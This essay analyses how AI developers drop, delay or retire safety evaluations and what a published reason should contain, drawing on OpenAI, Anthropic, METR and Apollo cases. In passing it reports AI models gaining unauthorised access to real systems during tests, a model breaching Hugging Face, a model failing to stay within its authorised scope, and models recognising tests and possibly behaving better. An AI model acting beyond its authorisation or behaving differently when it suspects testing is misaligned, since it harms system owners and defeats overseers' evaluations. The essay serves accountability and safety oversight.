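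Experts disagreed about the decision. One safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Monitoring can stop a propaganda campaign that uses OpenAI's products only after the campaign has begun, and it doesn't measure a new model's persuasiveness before release.

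The old category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. In 2025, OpenAI placed these abilities under new "research categories" and promised to work on ways of measuring them, which is weaker than promising to test each model. A reader of the change log would learn that persuasion had been removed, but would have to compare the definitions in both documents to find out where these two tests went.

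The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. But OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand, and it still makes no definite promise to test for this risk before a release. The framework also requires OpenAI to publish material changes, with justifications, within 30 days, which would have helped in 2025. This requirement applies only to the legal framework, and the company doesn't define "material".

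### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework again. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company suspected that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way.

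OpenAI wrote in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, in which the company declared on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, cited the existing framework and linked to the announcement from April 2025. No new version appears to have come out by early December. "Expect" is too weak for a firm promise, and OpenAI may have been surprised by how quickly Astra improved. But the company still missed an update it had foreseen, and readers can establish this from the two public documents.

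OpenAI has also described new practices outside its Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said that developers should have to document the risks in a structured way before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI was working on a framework for this. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company tests how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. This description of monitor testing is definite enough to count as an announced evaluation, so if the next system card has no such result, readers can ask why. Readers who had seen only the Preparedness Framework would not know to ask.

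### Postponed releases

Postponing a release to finish testing delays the product but doesn't count as dropping or delaying an evaluation. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to allow more safety tests. Its new framework still mentioned fine-tuning for this sort of release, and the company had good reason to wait, because it can't recall weights once people have copied them. Customers may have wanted to know when the model would arrive, but OpenAI had not put it into use without the promised tests.

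GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of testing that affected a decision. OpenAI shelved a release planned for October 2026 after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI gave a milder account in November, saying it had held the model back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Both accounts describe a company acting on its evaluations. Treating the delay as a missed evaluation would discourage companies from doing this, because they could avoid the charge by releasing the model on time.

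When a company postpones the evaluations themselves, any that had an announced date count as delayed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required stronger isolation for research that involved Astra, and in August it said that a significant number of tasks remained paused until they met the new standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to carry out safety and security work, according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI published its reason, which is a good one because the tests themselves could have been dangerous. But it did not list the paused evaluations in its August post, so outsiders can't tell whether it had announced any of them or check that it later ran them.

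### Tests that models now pass easily

A developer may also drop a test because its results are no longer very informative. A model "passes" a test for a dangerous ability by showing that it has the ability. OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of risk, but that passing them does not prove the model has reached that level. Such a test is useful as long as models fail it. Once every new model passes, the result neither reassures the developer nor establishes how dangerous the model is.

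Zero Energy may soon be in this position, since a pass by the successor to the two Astra models would surprise nobody. The time and cost of each run could still show progress, but someone will eventually need to build a harder simulation, which may again take months.

Retiring a test like this needn't count as missing an evaluation if the developer replaces it with a harder test of the same ability, or assumes that the model has reached the higher level of risk and applies the safeguards that level requires. Either course preserves the purpose of the original test. OpenAI says it has sometimes taken the second, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. If the developer does neither, it has in effect missed an evaluation, however outdated the old test was, because it continues to act as if the model is below the dangerous level after losing its evidence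 for that.

Dropping tests of good behaviour requires more care. If all recent models pass a test of refusing dangerous requests, it may still be worth running, because a new model could do worse and the test probably costs little to run. A model might also pass because it recognised the test. In that case, a perfect score is a reason to design a better test, and dropping the old one without a replacement would leave the developer knowing less about a model that may have learned to look safe.

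A developer that retires a test should therefore say so before the next release and name the replacement. If it waits until it has seen the new model's score, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the test because the test had become too easy or because the result was unwelcome. If it can afford to, the developer should also run both the old and new tests on at least one model, since otherwise a lower score on the harder test could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

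## What a published reason has to contain

A published reason is useful only if it is specific enough for people outside the company to check or dispute. A developer can admit to missing an evaluation without giving any reason, or can give one so general that it would fit any missed test at any company.

### Notices, explanations, justifications and excuses

Suppose a developer promised an outside test of a model's hacking ability and then released the model without it. The developer could publish any of these statements.

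| Kind of statement | Example | How an outsider could dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission notice | "The outside hacking test did not take place before release." | Ask the evaluator |
| Explanation | "The evaluator's servers failed in the week we had set aside." | Ask whether and when they failed |
| Justification | "Releasing was still right, because the model did worse than its predecessor on our own hacking tests." | Examine the scores, or argue that the company's own tests are no substitute |
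| Excuse | "We could not have foreseen the failure, and no other evaluator was free." | Find an evaluator that was free |
| Stock phrase | "We continually adapt our testing to a fast-moving field." | Impossible |

People easily mistake an explanation for a justification. Broken servers might explain why a company didn't run a test that week, but not why it released the model instead of waiting. To justify the release, the company has to show that it was the right decision. An excuse concedes that something went wrong but denies that the company was to blame, so a company that was right to release the model without the test doesn't need one.

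If a published reason would still fit after changing the model's name and the date, it is a stock phrase, and readers learn nothing about the case from it. Companies have long used such phrases under rules that let them explain instead of comply. They can report results just as vaguely. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, criticise Meta for publishing a single sentence on its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons of mass destruction. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers can't tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards.

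A specific reason can be short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out the airline part of a customer-service test and explains in one sentence that the test's public version still contained loopholes Anthropic had reported with its previous model. The test measured usefulness, not safety, but readers can tell from the sentence what was left out and why, and anyone can check whether the loopholes were still there.

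### Six minimum contents

A published reason should include at least what the developer had announced, what it did instead, what caused the change, who decided, which risk is now less well understood, and the new date for the test or a statement that there is none.

Readers need to know both what the company announced and what it did instead to tell how far it fell short. The cause helps them judge whether the same thing will happen with the next model. A job title is enough to identify who made the decision. It matters whether that was a safety team, a chief executive or an outside evaluator, but the public doesn't need an employee's name. A new date lets anyone follow up, and a statement that there is no new date stops people from waiting for a test that will never happen.

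To describe the risk, a developer need only state the question that the test was supposed to answer and what other evidence it has. Most readers can't work out either from the name of a benchmark. Developers will probably object to this requirement the most. They could say that nobody knows what an unfinished test would have found, but the description doesn't have to predict the result.

The minimum deliberately leaves out justifications and excuses. A company that made a mistake has no justification, and requiring one would encourage it to invent one. It should be able to write "we forgot to book the evaluator" and stop there. If it wants to defend its decision, it can do so after stating the facts.

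The developer already knows all six items, and for a short delay they fit into a sentence or two.

### What was announced and what happened instead

Anthropic's account of its pause in outside cyber testing covers the cause very well but leaves out much of what the company had planned and what it missed. On 30 July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported another incident, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

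On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and had briefly paused its own. It said it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It also searched transcripts of recent tests for escapes and moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation.

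The outside tests had resumed by the time of the post, under new rules for evaluators. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits and confirm beforehand that the task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for workarounds. Readers therefore know why Anthropic stopped the tests and what had to change before they resumed. The justification is also strong, because continuing could have harmed people who weren't involved in the tests.

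But Anthropic didn't give the dates of the pause or name the evaluators and models involved. It mentioned "several weeks" only for some paused training environments. Anthropic told Axios, for the article *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it had paused those environments to have time to add monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It did not say whether it had released any model without an outside cyber test that the model would otherwise have had. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company missed any announced evaluation, as with OpenAI's pause that month. Anthropic could have solved this by adding a sentence that listed the postponed tests.

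The details that Anthropic did provide allowed its critics to make specific criticisms. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

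The congressional office was right to ask whether the problem went deeper than one faulty setup, although a company's lawyers might take this as a reason to publish fewer dates. Anthropic had already said in August that it did, blaming the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the setup. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

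### The cause

A company can be candid about a lapse and still leave its cause unclear. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, October 2024) included the results of the company's first review of whether it had followed its own safety framework. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had also replaced some placeholder tests when the policy was unclear about how to record such changes, and it thought standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance in some tests.

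ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' policies, preserves Anthropic's fuller wording. The evaluations were due every three months. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin in its old policy.

Outsiders could hardly have noticed a three-day delay, so Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. The company wrote that it used the extra days "to refine and improve our evaluations". This could mean it chose to finish late to run better tests, which would justify the delay. It could equally mean the tests were late for another reason and Anthropic made good use of the time.

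A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical discussion of the new policy, suggested a more definite cause. The old policy set a deadline for finishing the evaluations instead of starting them, which is awkward for a company that doesn't know how long they will take. The commenter was guessing, but if the guess is right, a practical solution is to set a date for starting them. Anthropic said only that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and better tracking of its compliance, which is consistent with the guess but also with simply wanting looser deadlines. It also didn't say who had decided to let the deadline pass.

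Developers can publish a reason even when it is embarrassing. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure", and admitted that a misaligned model could exploit such a role to influence its own tests. It did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. A company that can admit to time pressure in a completed test can also give it as the reason a test is missing.

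### Who decided

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, and may have behaved better as a result. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Anthropic published this account in the system card and noted that Apollo had co-written and endorsed it.

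This is the most complete of the reasons examined here. It gives the dates of access, describes Apollo's work, names the cause, and says that the decision was Apollo's. It also warns that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". Without this warning, many people would have taken the absence of egregious misalignment as good news.

Because the reason is specific, readers can compare it with other evidence in the same card. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Apollo's result may have been different because the two organisations used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the model. AISI also found that Opus 4.6 was better than the earlier models at recognising a test when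 asked. Given two conversations, one of them a test, it identified the test 80% of the time. Apollo's worry therefore seems well founded, but how often a model mentions being tested is clearly a poor measure of how often it can recognise a test.

Apollo's account is less clear about time. Anthropic published the card within two weeks of first giving Apollo access. The model's awareness of being tested made the existing tests uninformative, but Apollo lacked the time for new ones, partly because of the release date Anthropic set. Neither company said whether Apollo had asked for more time or Anthropic had offered it. A complete reason would cover both Apollo's decision not to give an assessment and Anthropic's decision to release the model without one.

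Anthropic gave no new date, saying only that it remained interested in further testing with Apollo and others. It also didn't say in that part of the card how the missing assessment affected its own confidence in the model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's findings, says the company buried the matter "as a procedural footnote". This is somewhat unfair, because the matter has its own heading, and Anthropic begins that section by saying the work was inconclusive. But the critic is right that Anthropic should have said what followed from it.

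When a developer says that an evaluator was responsible for a missed test, the evaluator should confirm it, because that would make the developer's excuse much more believable. In the discussion of the 2024 policy, someone writing for Anthropic said they knew of no outside organisation that could currently do a thorough audit. Another commenter, writing for METR, accepted that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company, but thought that developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. If METR ever had a formal arrangement with a developer and missed evaluations for lack of capacity, the commenter expected that both would want to say publicly that METR was at fault.

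### Reasons for not following an evaluator's advice

The terms of a review can do much to determine which reasons the public sees. An example is METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025 for further safety tests. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for dangerous tasks to find out whether an attacker could bring it to the High level of OpenAI's safety framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR reviewed the methods of these experiments, but not whether OpenAI should release the model.

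OpenAI reported in the model card that it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and gave its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR's table lists eight as adopted, probably because METR regards its request for clear risk criteria as only partly met. OpenAI followed five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six on additional tests. It had never announced the tests it rejected, but explaining the rejections was still good practice because it lets other experts judge whether the tests would have been worthwhile.

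But OpenAI had limited in advance what METR could recommend. A proposal was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. If METR thought the model needed a three-month laboratory study, it could not recommend one, so OpenAI never had to explain why it did not run one.

OpenAI's weakest answer was about the criteria for classifying a model as High. It said it decided through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more", which would be equally true of any model. When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The second answer is better because it makes a claim that could be false, though only OpenAI's employees or an auditor with access to its records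 could check it.

METR's non-disclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a passage that mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The passage concerned OpenAI's response on the risk criteria, so the public lost information about the area where OpenAI's answers were least satisfactory. METR did disclose the removal, the subject of the passage and OpenAI's reason for objecting, which may be as much as an evaluator can do under such an agreement.

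If a developer has the right to approve an evaluator's account of a missed test, the account should mention that right. Anthropic said that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed its summary, so readers know that Apollo accepted the wording, but not whether Anthropic or Apollo had the final say.

### What reporting standards ask

Existing proposals for better reporting would improve descriptions of completed tests but do little to reveal missing ones. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports. They recognize that companies can test or disclose selectively, and they cite Merck, which concealed worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. But their summary checklist has no question about planned tests that a company did not run or report.

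A few of STREAM's questions come close to asking why a test was dropped. STREAM asks companies that did not compare the model with human experts why a comparison would have been inappropriate or impractical. It also asks whether the company registered in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about the results. But these questions only cover tests that are already in the report, so a developer could leave out its most alarming test and still get full marks for the others. Reed and colleagues' scores for the three reports could measure how well the companies described their tests, but not whether any were missing.

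*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results for thousands of models and marks the gaps in them, partly to help readers identify what a report omits. The system mostly detects missing details of published results, such as the settings a tester used. Its underlying framework, drawn from 52 papers, also covers plans made before a test. Reuel and colleagues left those plans to separate registers because they feared that evaluators would not adopt a system that made them fill in fields about things they had never published. That fear is reasonable, but a test that never took place usually leaves nothing for the system to collect.

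Their data also suggest why a missing result matters. In the collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. If that party had not reported, readers would have had no result. Most of these benchmarks are not safety evaluations, so the exact figure may not hold for safety evaluations.

Either standard could address the problem by adding one item. The developer would list every evaluation it had announced for the model, mark each as completed, changed or not run, and give a reason for each change or omission. The list would be short, and the developer could copy most of it from its own announcements. It would not reveal tests that the developer never announced.

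### A worked example

Imagine that a company announces a biology test with 40 experts, to take place before it releases a model. Half of the experts will plan a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help and half without it, and judges will mark each plan out of 100. In the end, only 12 experts take part, and the test finishes nine days after the release. A poor notice might read:

> We take biological safety extremely seriously and continually refine our evaluations. Some expert testing for this release followed an adjusted timeline. We remain confident that the model is safe.

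A good notice is longer but still has only three sentences:

> On 3 March we announced that, before releasing our model, we would run a test with 40 biologists to see whether it helps people plan dangerous laboratory work. Twelve took part, and the test finished on 28 May, nine days after release. Background checks on the other 28 took longer than we had allowed, and our chief executive decided on 17 May not to wait for them. As a result, we know less than planned about how much the model helps trained biologists, and we could have missed even a large effect. We will test the other 28 by 31 July and publish the combined result, whatever it is.

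| Content | Poor notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company announced | Missing | 40 biologists, before release |
| What it did instead | "Some" testing, "adjusted timeline" | 12 biologists, nine days after release |
| Cause | Missing | Slow background checks |
| Who decided | Missing | The chief executive, on 17 May |
| Risk now less well known | Missing, and replaced by reassurance | Help for trained biologists with dangerous work |
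| New date | Missing | 31 July |

Every sentence of the poor notice could be true. But the same wording would also fit a test of hacking or persuasion, and a reader might not realise that the company had broken a promise.

The good notice's warning about a large effect is based on simple statistics. Suppose the marks within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 experts in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the group averages would be about 13 points. With six in each group, it would be about 26. If the small test found no difference, the model might still raise experts' average mark by 25 points. A company that reported only "no significant uplift" would be hiding that its test could miss an effect this large.

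Others can also challenge the good notice. The biologists could say when their background checks were complete, and employees could object if the company had really stopped because the first 12 results looked bad. Because the company has promised to publish the combined result "whatever it is", it cannot choose to test the remaining experts only if it dislikes the early figures.

The good notice still came late. On the day of the release, the company already knew that the test wasn't finished and why. It should have published most of the notice then, when customers were deciding whether to use the model, and added the number of participants and the finishing date nine days later.

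## Whether announcing an evaluation creates a duty to explain its omission

A developer that releases a model without an important safety test may be acting recklessly whether or not it ever announced the test. The argument from commitment covers a narrower matter, namely what the developer owes people because it announced the test. It has four premises:

1. An announcement invites other people to rely on it.
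2. Anyone who invites reliance and then departs from the plan owes those people a timely account.
3. Admitting to a missed test is not enough, because the right response depends on the cause.
4. The people who rely on announcements include the public, so the account should be public.

If the premises are true, developers should publish their reasons even where no law requires it. It doesn't follow that they must run every test they announce, since they may have a good reason not to.

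### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most useful real case for judging the premises involves a pledge to pause rather than a promise to test. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and safeguards to match. Anthropic pledged to pause training or deployment if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

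Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons at the same time. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the risk unclear, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of nonbinding goals and a risk report every three to six months.

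Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old version, finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to stop work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Anthropic was less open about a change more closely related to testing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed as under active assessment. The policy contains no explanation. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic was still running cyber tests that summer, so the removal didn't mean that it had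 stopped, but readers in February had no way to know that.

### Whether announcements invite reliance

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argues that the duty to keep promises comes from a more general duty not to mislead people about what we will do. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, summarises the several principles he proposes. Only one of them, the principle of fidelity, requires people to do what they led others to expect. It applies when someone deliberately assures another person, who wants the assurance, that they will do something. They must then do it unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification. Under the other principles, someone who has created an expectation without promising anything may instead warn people that it is mistaken or compensate them for their losses.

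A signed pledge seems to be the kind of assurance Scanlon describes. A test mentioned in a blog post may create only an expectation, but both encourage people to rely on them.

People who want to know that someone will test a powerful model for dangerous abilities can have a claim against a developer that announces such a test, even if the announcement doesn't change their plans. This matters because most people never read a system card, so few may rely on announced tests. Scanlon's example of the guilty secret illustrates this. You promise a man, at his request, not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, but you still wrong him if you tell the story, because he wanted to be sure that you wouldn't.

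A caveat protects a developer only if people hear it as clearly as the promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and from the second version on, it also said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Yet Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, wrote in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In a reply quoted in thezvi's critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted that many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

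The hedge also included a promise to explain. Anthropic wrote that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. People who had read the hedge therefore knew that Anthropic might not pause, but they could still expect an explanation if it didn't. A developer could defeat the premise by announcing that it may drop any test without saying so, but that announcement wouldn't reassure anyone.

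A harder case for Scanlon is the "profligate pal", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). This friend has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If the duty comes from the expectation, he seems to have no duty. Some people already see AI companies this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote that he had never had the "tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. It would be absurd if a developer could escape its duties by being unreliable enough. Joseph Raz and David Owens avoid this result because they think a promise creates an obligation directly, whatever the other person expects. Their view supports the premise for pledges, but it may not support it for a loose announcement by a company that nobody believes.

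### Whether a timely notice is enough

Anthropic explained its change before the pledge had required it to stop anything. thezvi thought this much better than quietly breaking the pledge later, though he still considered it a broken promise. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Thomas said many employees had had access to near-final drafts for at least three months. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in late 2025 because of the pledge would have good reason to think the explanation came late, even though a company doesn't owe the public notice of every draft and the board had approved the new version only recently. Commenters said people had made career decisions based on the pledge, while Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

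Perhaps a developer owes only timely notice. Under Scanlon's more lenient principles, it has done its duty if it warns people before they act on a false expectation, and it needn't say why its plans changed. Some philosophers go further and hold that even a full promise obliges us only to warn people in time.

This objection is right about reliance when the announcement is loose. It is weaker against pledges, at least if Scanlon is correct that only consent or a special justification releases someone from a promise. The public has no practical way to consent to a missed test, so a developer that misses one needs a justification, and people can't judge whether it has one until they hear it.

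Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, also treats reasons as part of an account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After a failure, he writes, the actor often has to provide explanations and justifications as well as data. A later work, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, calls this a "reason-giving requirement".

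Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, and his definition can't prove that a private company is accountable to anyone. But he says the obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. Anthropic said that version 3.0 would increase the "transparency and accountability" of its decisions. On Bovens' definition, a company that makes this claim has accepted that it owes reasons for its decisions as well as notice of them.

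### Why the cause matters

If a developer admits that an outside hacking test didn't take place but doesn't say why, customers can't tell how to respond. If the evaluator was short of staff, they can wait for the new date. If the developer stopped the test because the early results were alarming, customers should put off using the model. If it skipped the test to meet a launch date, customers have reason to doubt its promises about the next model as well.

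When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, it said the reason was the model's possibly Critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Knowing this, other companies could start preparing their networks for a much more capable attacker. If OpenAI had said only that work was behind schedule, people might have assumed ordinary engineering problems.

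Sceptics will reply that developers write these reasons themselves and will pick the most flattering ones. If a test is late both because the laboratory was busy and because managers didn't care about it, the company can truthfully give only the first reason. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct.

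A published reason doesn't prove why an evaluation was dropped or delayed, but it gives employees and evaluators a definite claim to contradict. It may also affect decisions inside the company, even when no outsider can check it. Karnofsky writes that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, colleagues considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk but did not rule them out. This is modest evidence, since Karnofsky was describing his own employer and defending a policy that relies heavily on such reports.

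### Whether the account should be public

A regulator or an auditor could receive the reasons instead of the public. It could demand documents, question the staff involved and keep secrets. Bovens' work seems to favour this option, because he holds that transparency alone is not accountability and that an explanation should go to a specific forum. METR's original proposal for policies like Anthropic's also supports it. METR advised a company that continued despite unacceptable risks to be explicit with its employees, its board and state authorities, but didn't mention the public.

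Developers should probably tell a regulator more than they tell the public, but telling a regulator doesn't replace telling the public. Customers can't adjust to a reason they never hear, and neither can people who don't use a dangerous model but would be harmed by it. Many places also have no regulator with the power to insist on an answer. AISI, for example, relies on the voluntary cooperation of the companies it tests.

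Publication can also help create a forum, which for Bovens can be journalists, a parliament or a court. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google and the congressional office that wrote to Anthropic could ask pointed questions because they had public statements to compare with the companies' conduct.

Anthropic's plan for its risk reports is a reasonable compromise. The public gets a version with some redactions, and in certain circumstances outside reviewers see a version with few or none. Developers could treat their reasons for missed tests the same way, giving the public a shorter account where the details would be dangerous. Any disclosure the law already requires is a separate matter.

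### The risk that developers will announce less

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, run the same eight tests on equally capable models and get the same results. Alder had announced ten tests and Birch had announced none. If only an announcement creates a duty to explain, Alder must explain why it dropped two tests, while Birch has nothing to explain. A reporter could write that Alder broke its word twice. Yet Birch's customers are no safer than Alder's, and they know less, because they can't tell whether Birch also planned ten tests and dropped two.

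Alder's managers would learn from this to announce fewer tests. Suppose that each test they plan has an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others. If they announce ten, they have only an 11% chance of finishing them all on time. If they announce one, the chance is 80%, and if they announce none, they have no deadline to miss. They could also wait until a test is complete before announcing it, but then outsiders could no longer use announcements to discover which tests are missing.

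Some evidence supports this worry. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known people would treat later changes as dishonourable. A commenter on thezvi's essay complained that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. The thin framework Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 may be another example, if the company promised so little because it feared a fine.

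But Karnofsky objects to the presumption that weakening a commitment is wrong in itself, which is harsher than a duty to explain. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and they can do this only if they know the reasons for it. He also liked how having to explain changes affected his colleagues. His testimony is therefore good evidence that developers will promise less if critics treat every revision as a betrayal, but much weaker evidence that they will do so if critics ask for a paragraph of explanation.

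Many of the critics accept this distinction too. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably after studying it, concluding that it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place that the company wouldn't follow. Good reasons can thus win a developer some sympathy, although Williams and Freund are only two readers.

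The distinction doesn't remove the problem entirely. An explanation gives critics more to attack, and a cautious lawyer may advise against any announcement that could lead to one. It is unclear how much this would deter developers, because they also benefit from announcing tests. Habryka says that Anthropic's pledge gave its employees social licence to work there. Karnofsky says that a public goal helped Anthropic coordinate many busy teams to make its models harder to jailbreak. A developer that stopped making announcements would lose such benefits. A pause could also make a company lose its place among the leading developers, while a notice about a missed test takes only a few sentences and causes some embarrassment. Developers would therefore probably cut back on announcing tests less than the removal of the pause pledge suggests.

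### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. They advised Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its framework.

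The previous edition of the index contained a different criticism, which Cumming (2025) announced in December under the headline *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A company can close such a gap by improving its practices or by lowering its commitments. Critics who measure only the gap will reward both equally, and lowering commitments is easier.

The index itself didn't reward silence. These are its grades for safety frameworks:

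| Developer | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| Z.ai | D- |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The four companies that had weakened their pledges received the four highest grades. The Institute told each of the bottom four to publish a full framework. Anthropic's overall grade was C+, unchanged from December. Reviewers who look at everything a company does can evidently criticise a broken commitment without ranking the company below those that committed to less.

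Companies that made promises get harsher news coverage. Axios's headline for its article on the index was about the companies' retreat from their pledges, a criticism that can't be made of a company that never pledged anything. Axios also noted that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its panelists share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades, but the changes to the pledges are on the public record.

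The findings show that competition alone can lead companies to weaken their promises, so even a small extra burden might matter. But they don't establish that a duty to explain makes developers promise less, because the companies had no general duty to explain and mainly cited competition as their reason.

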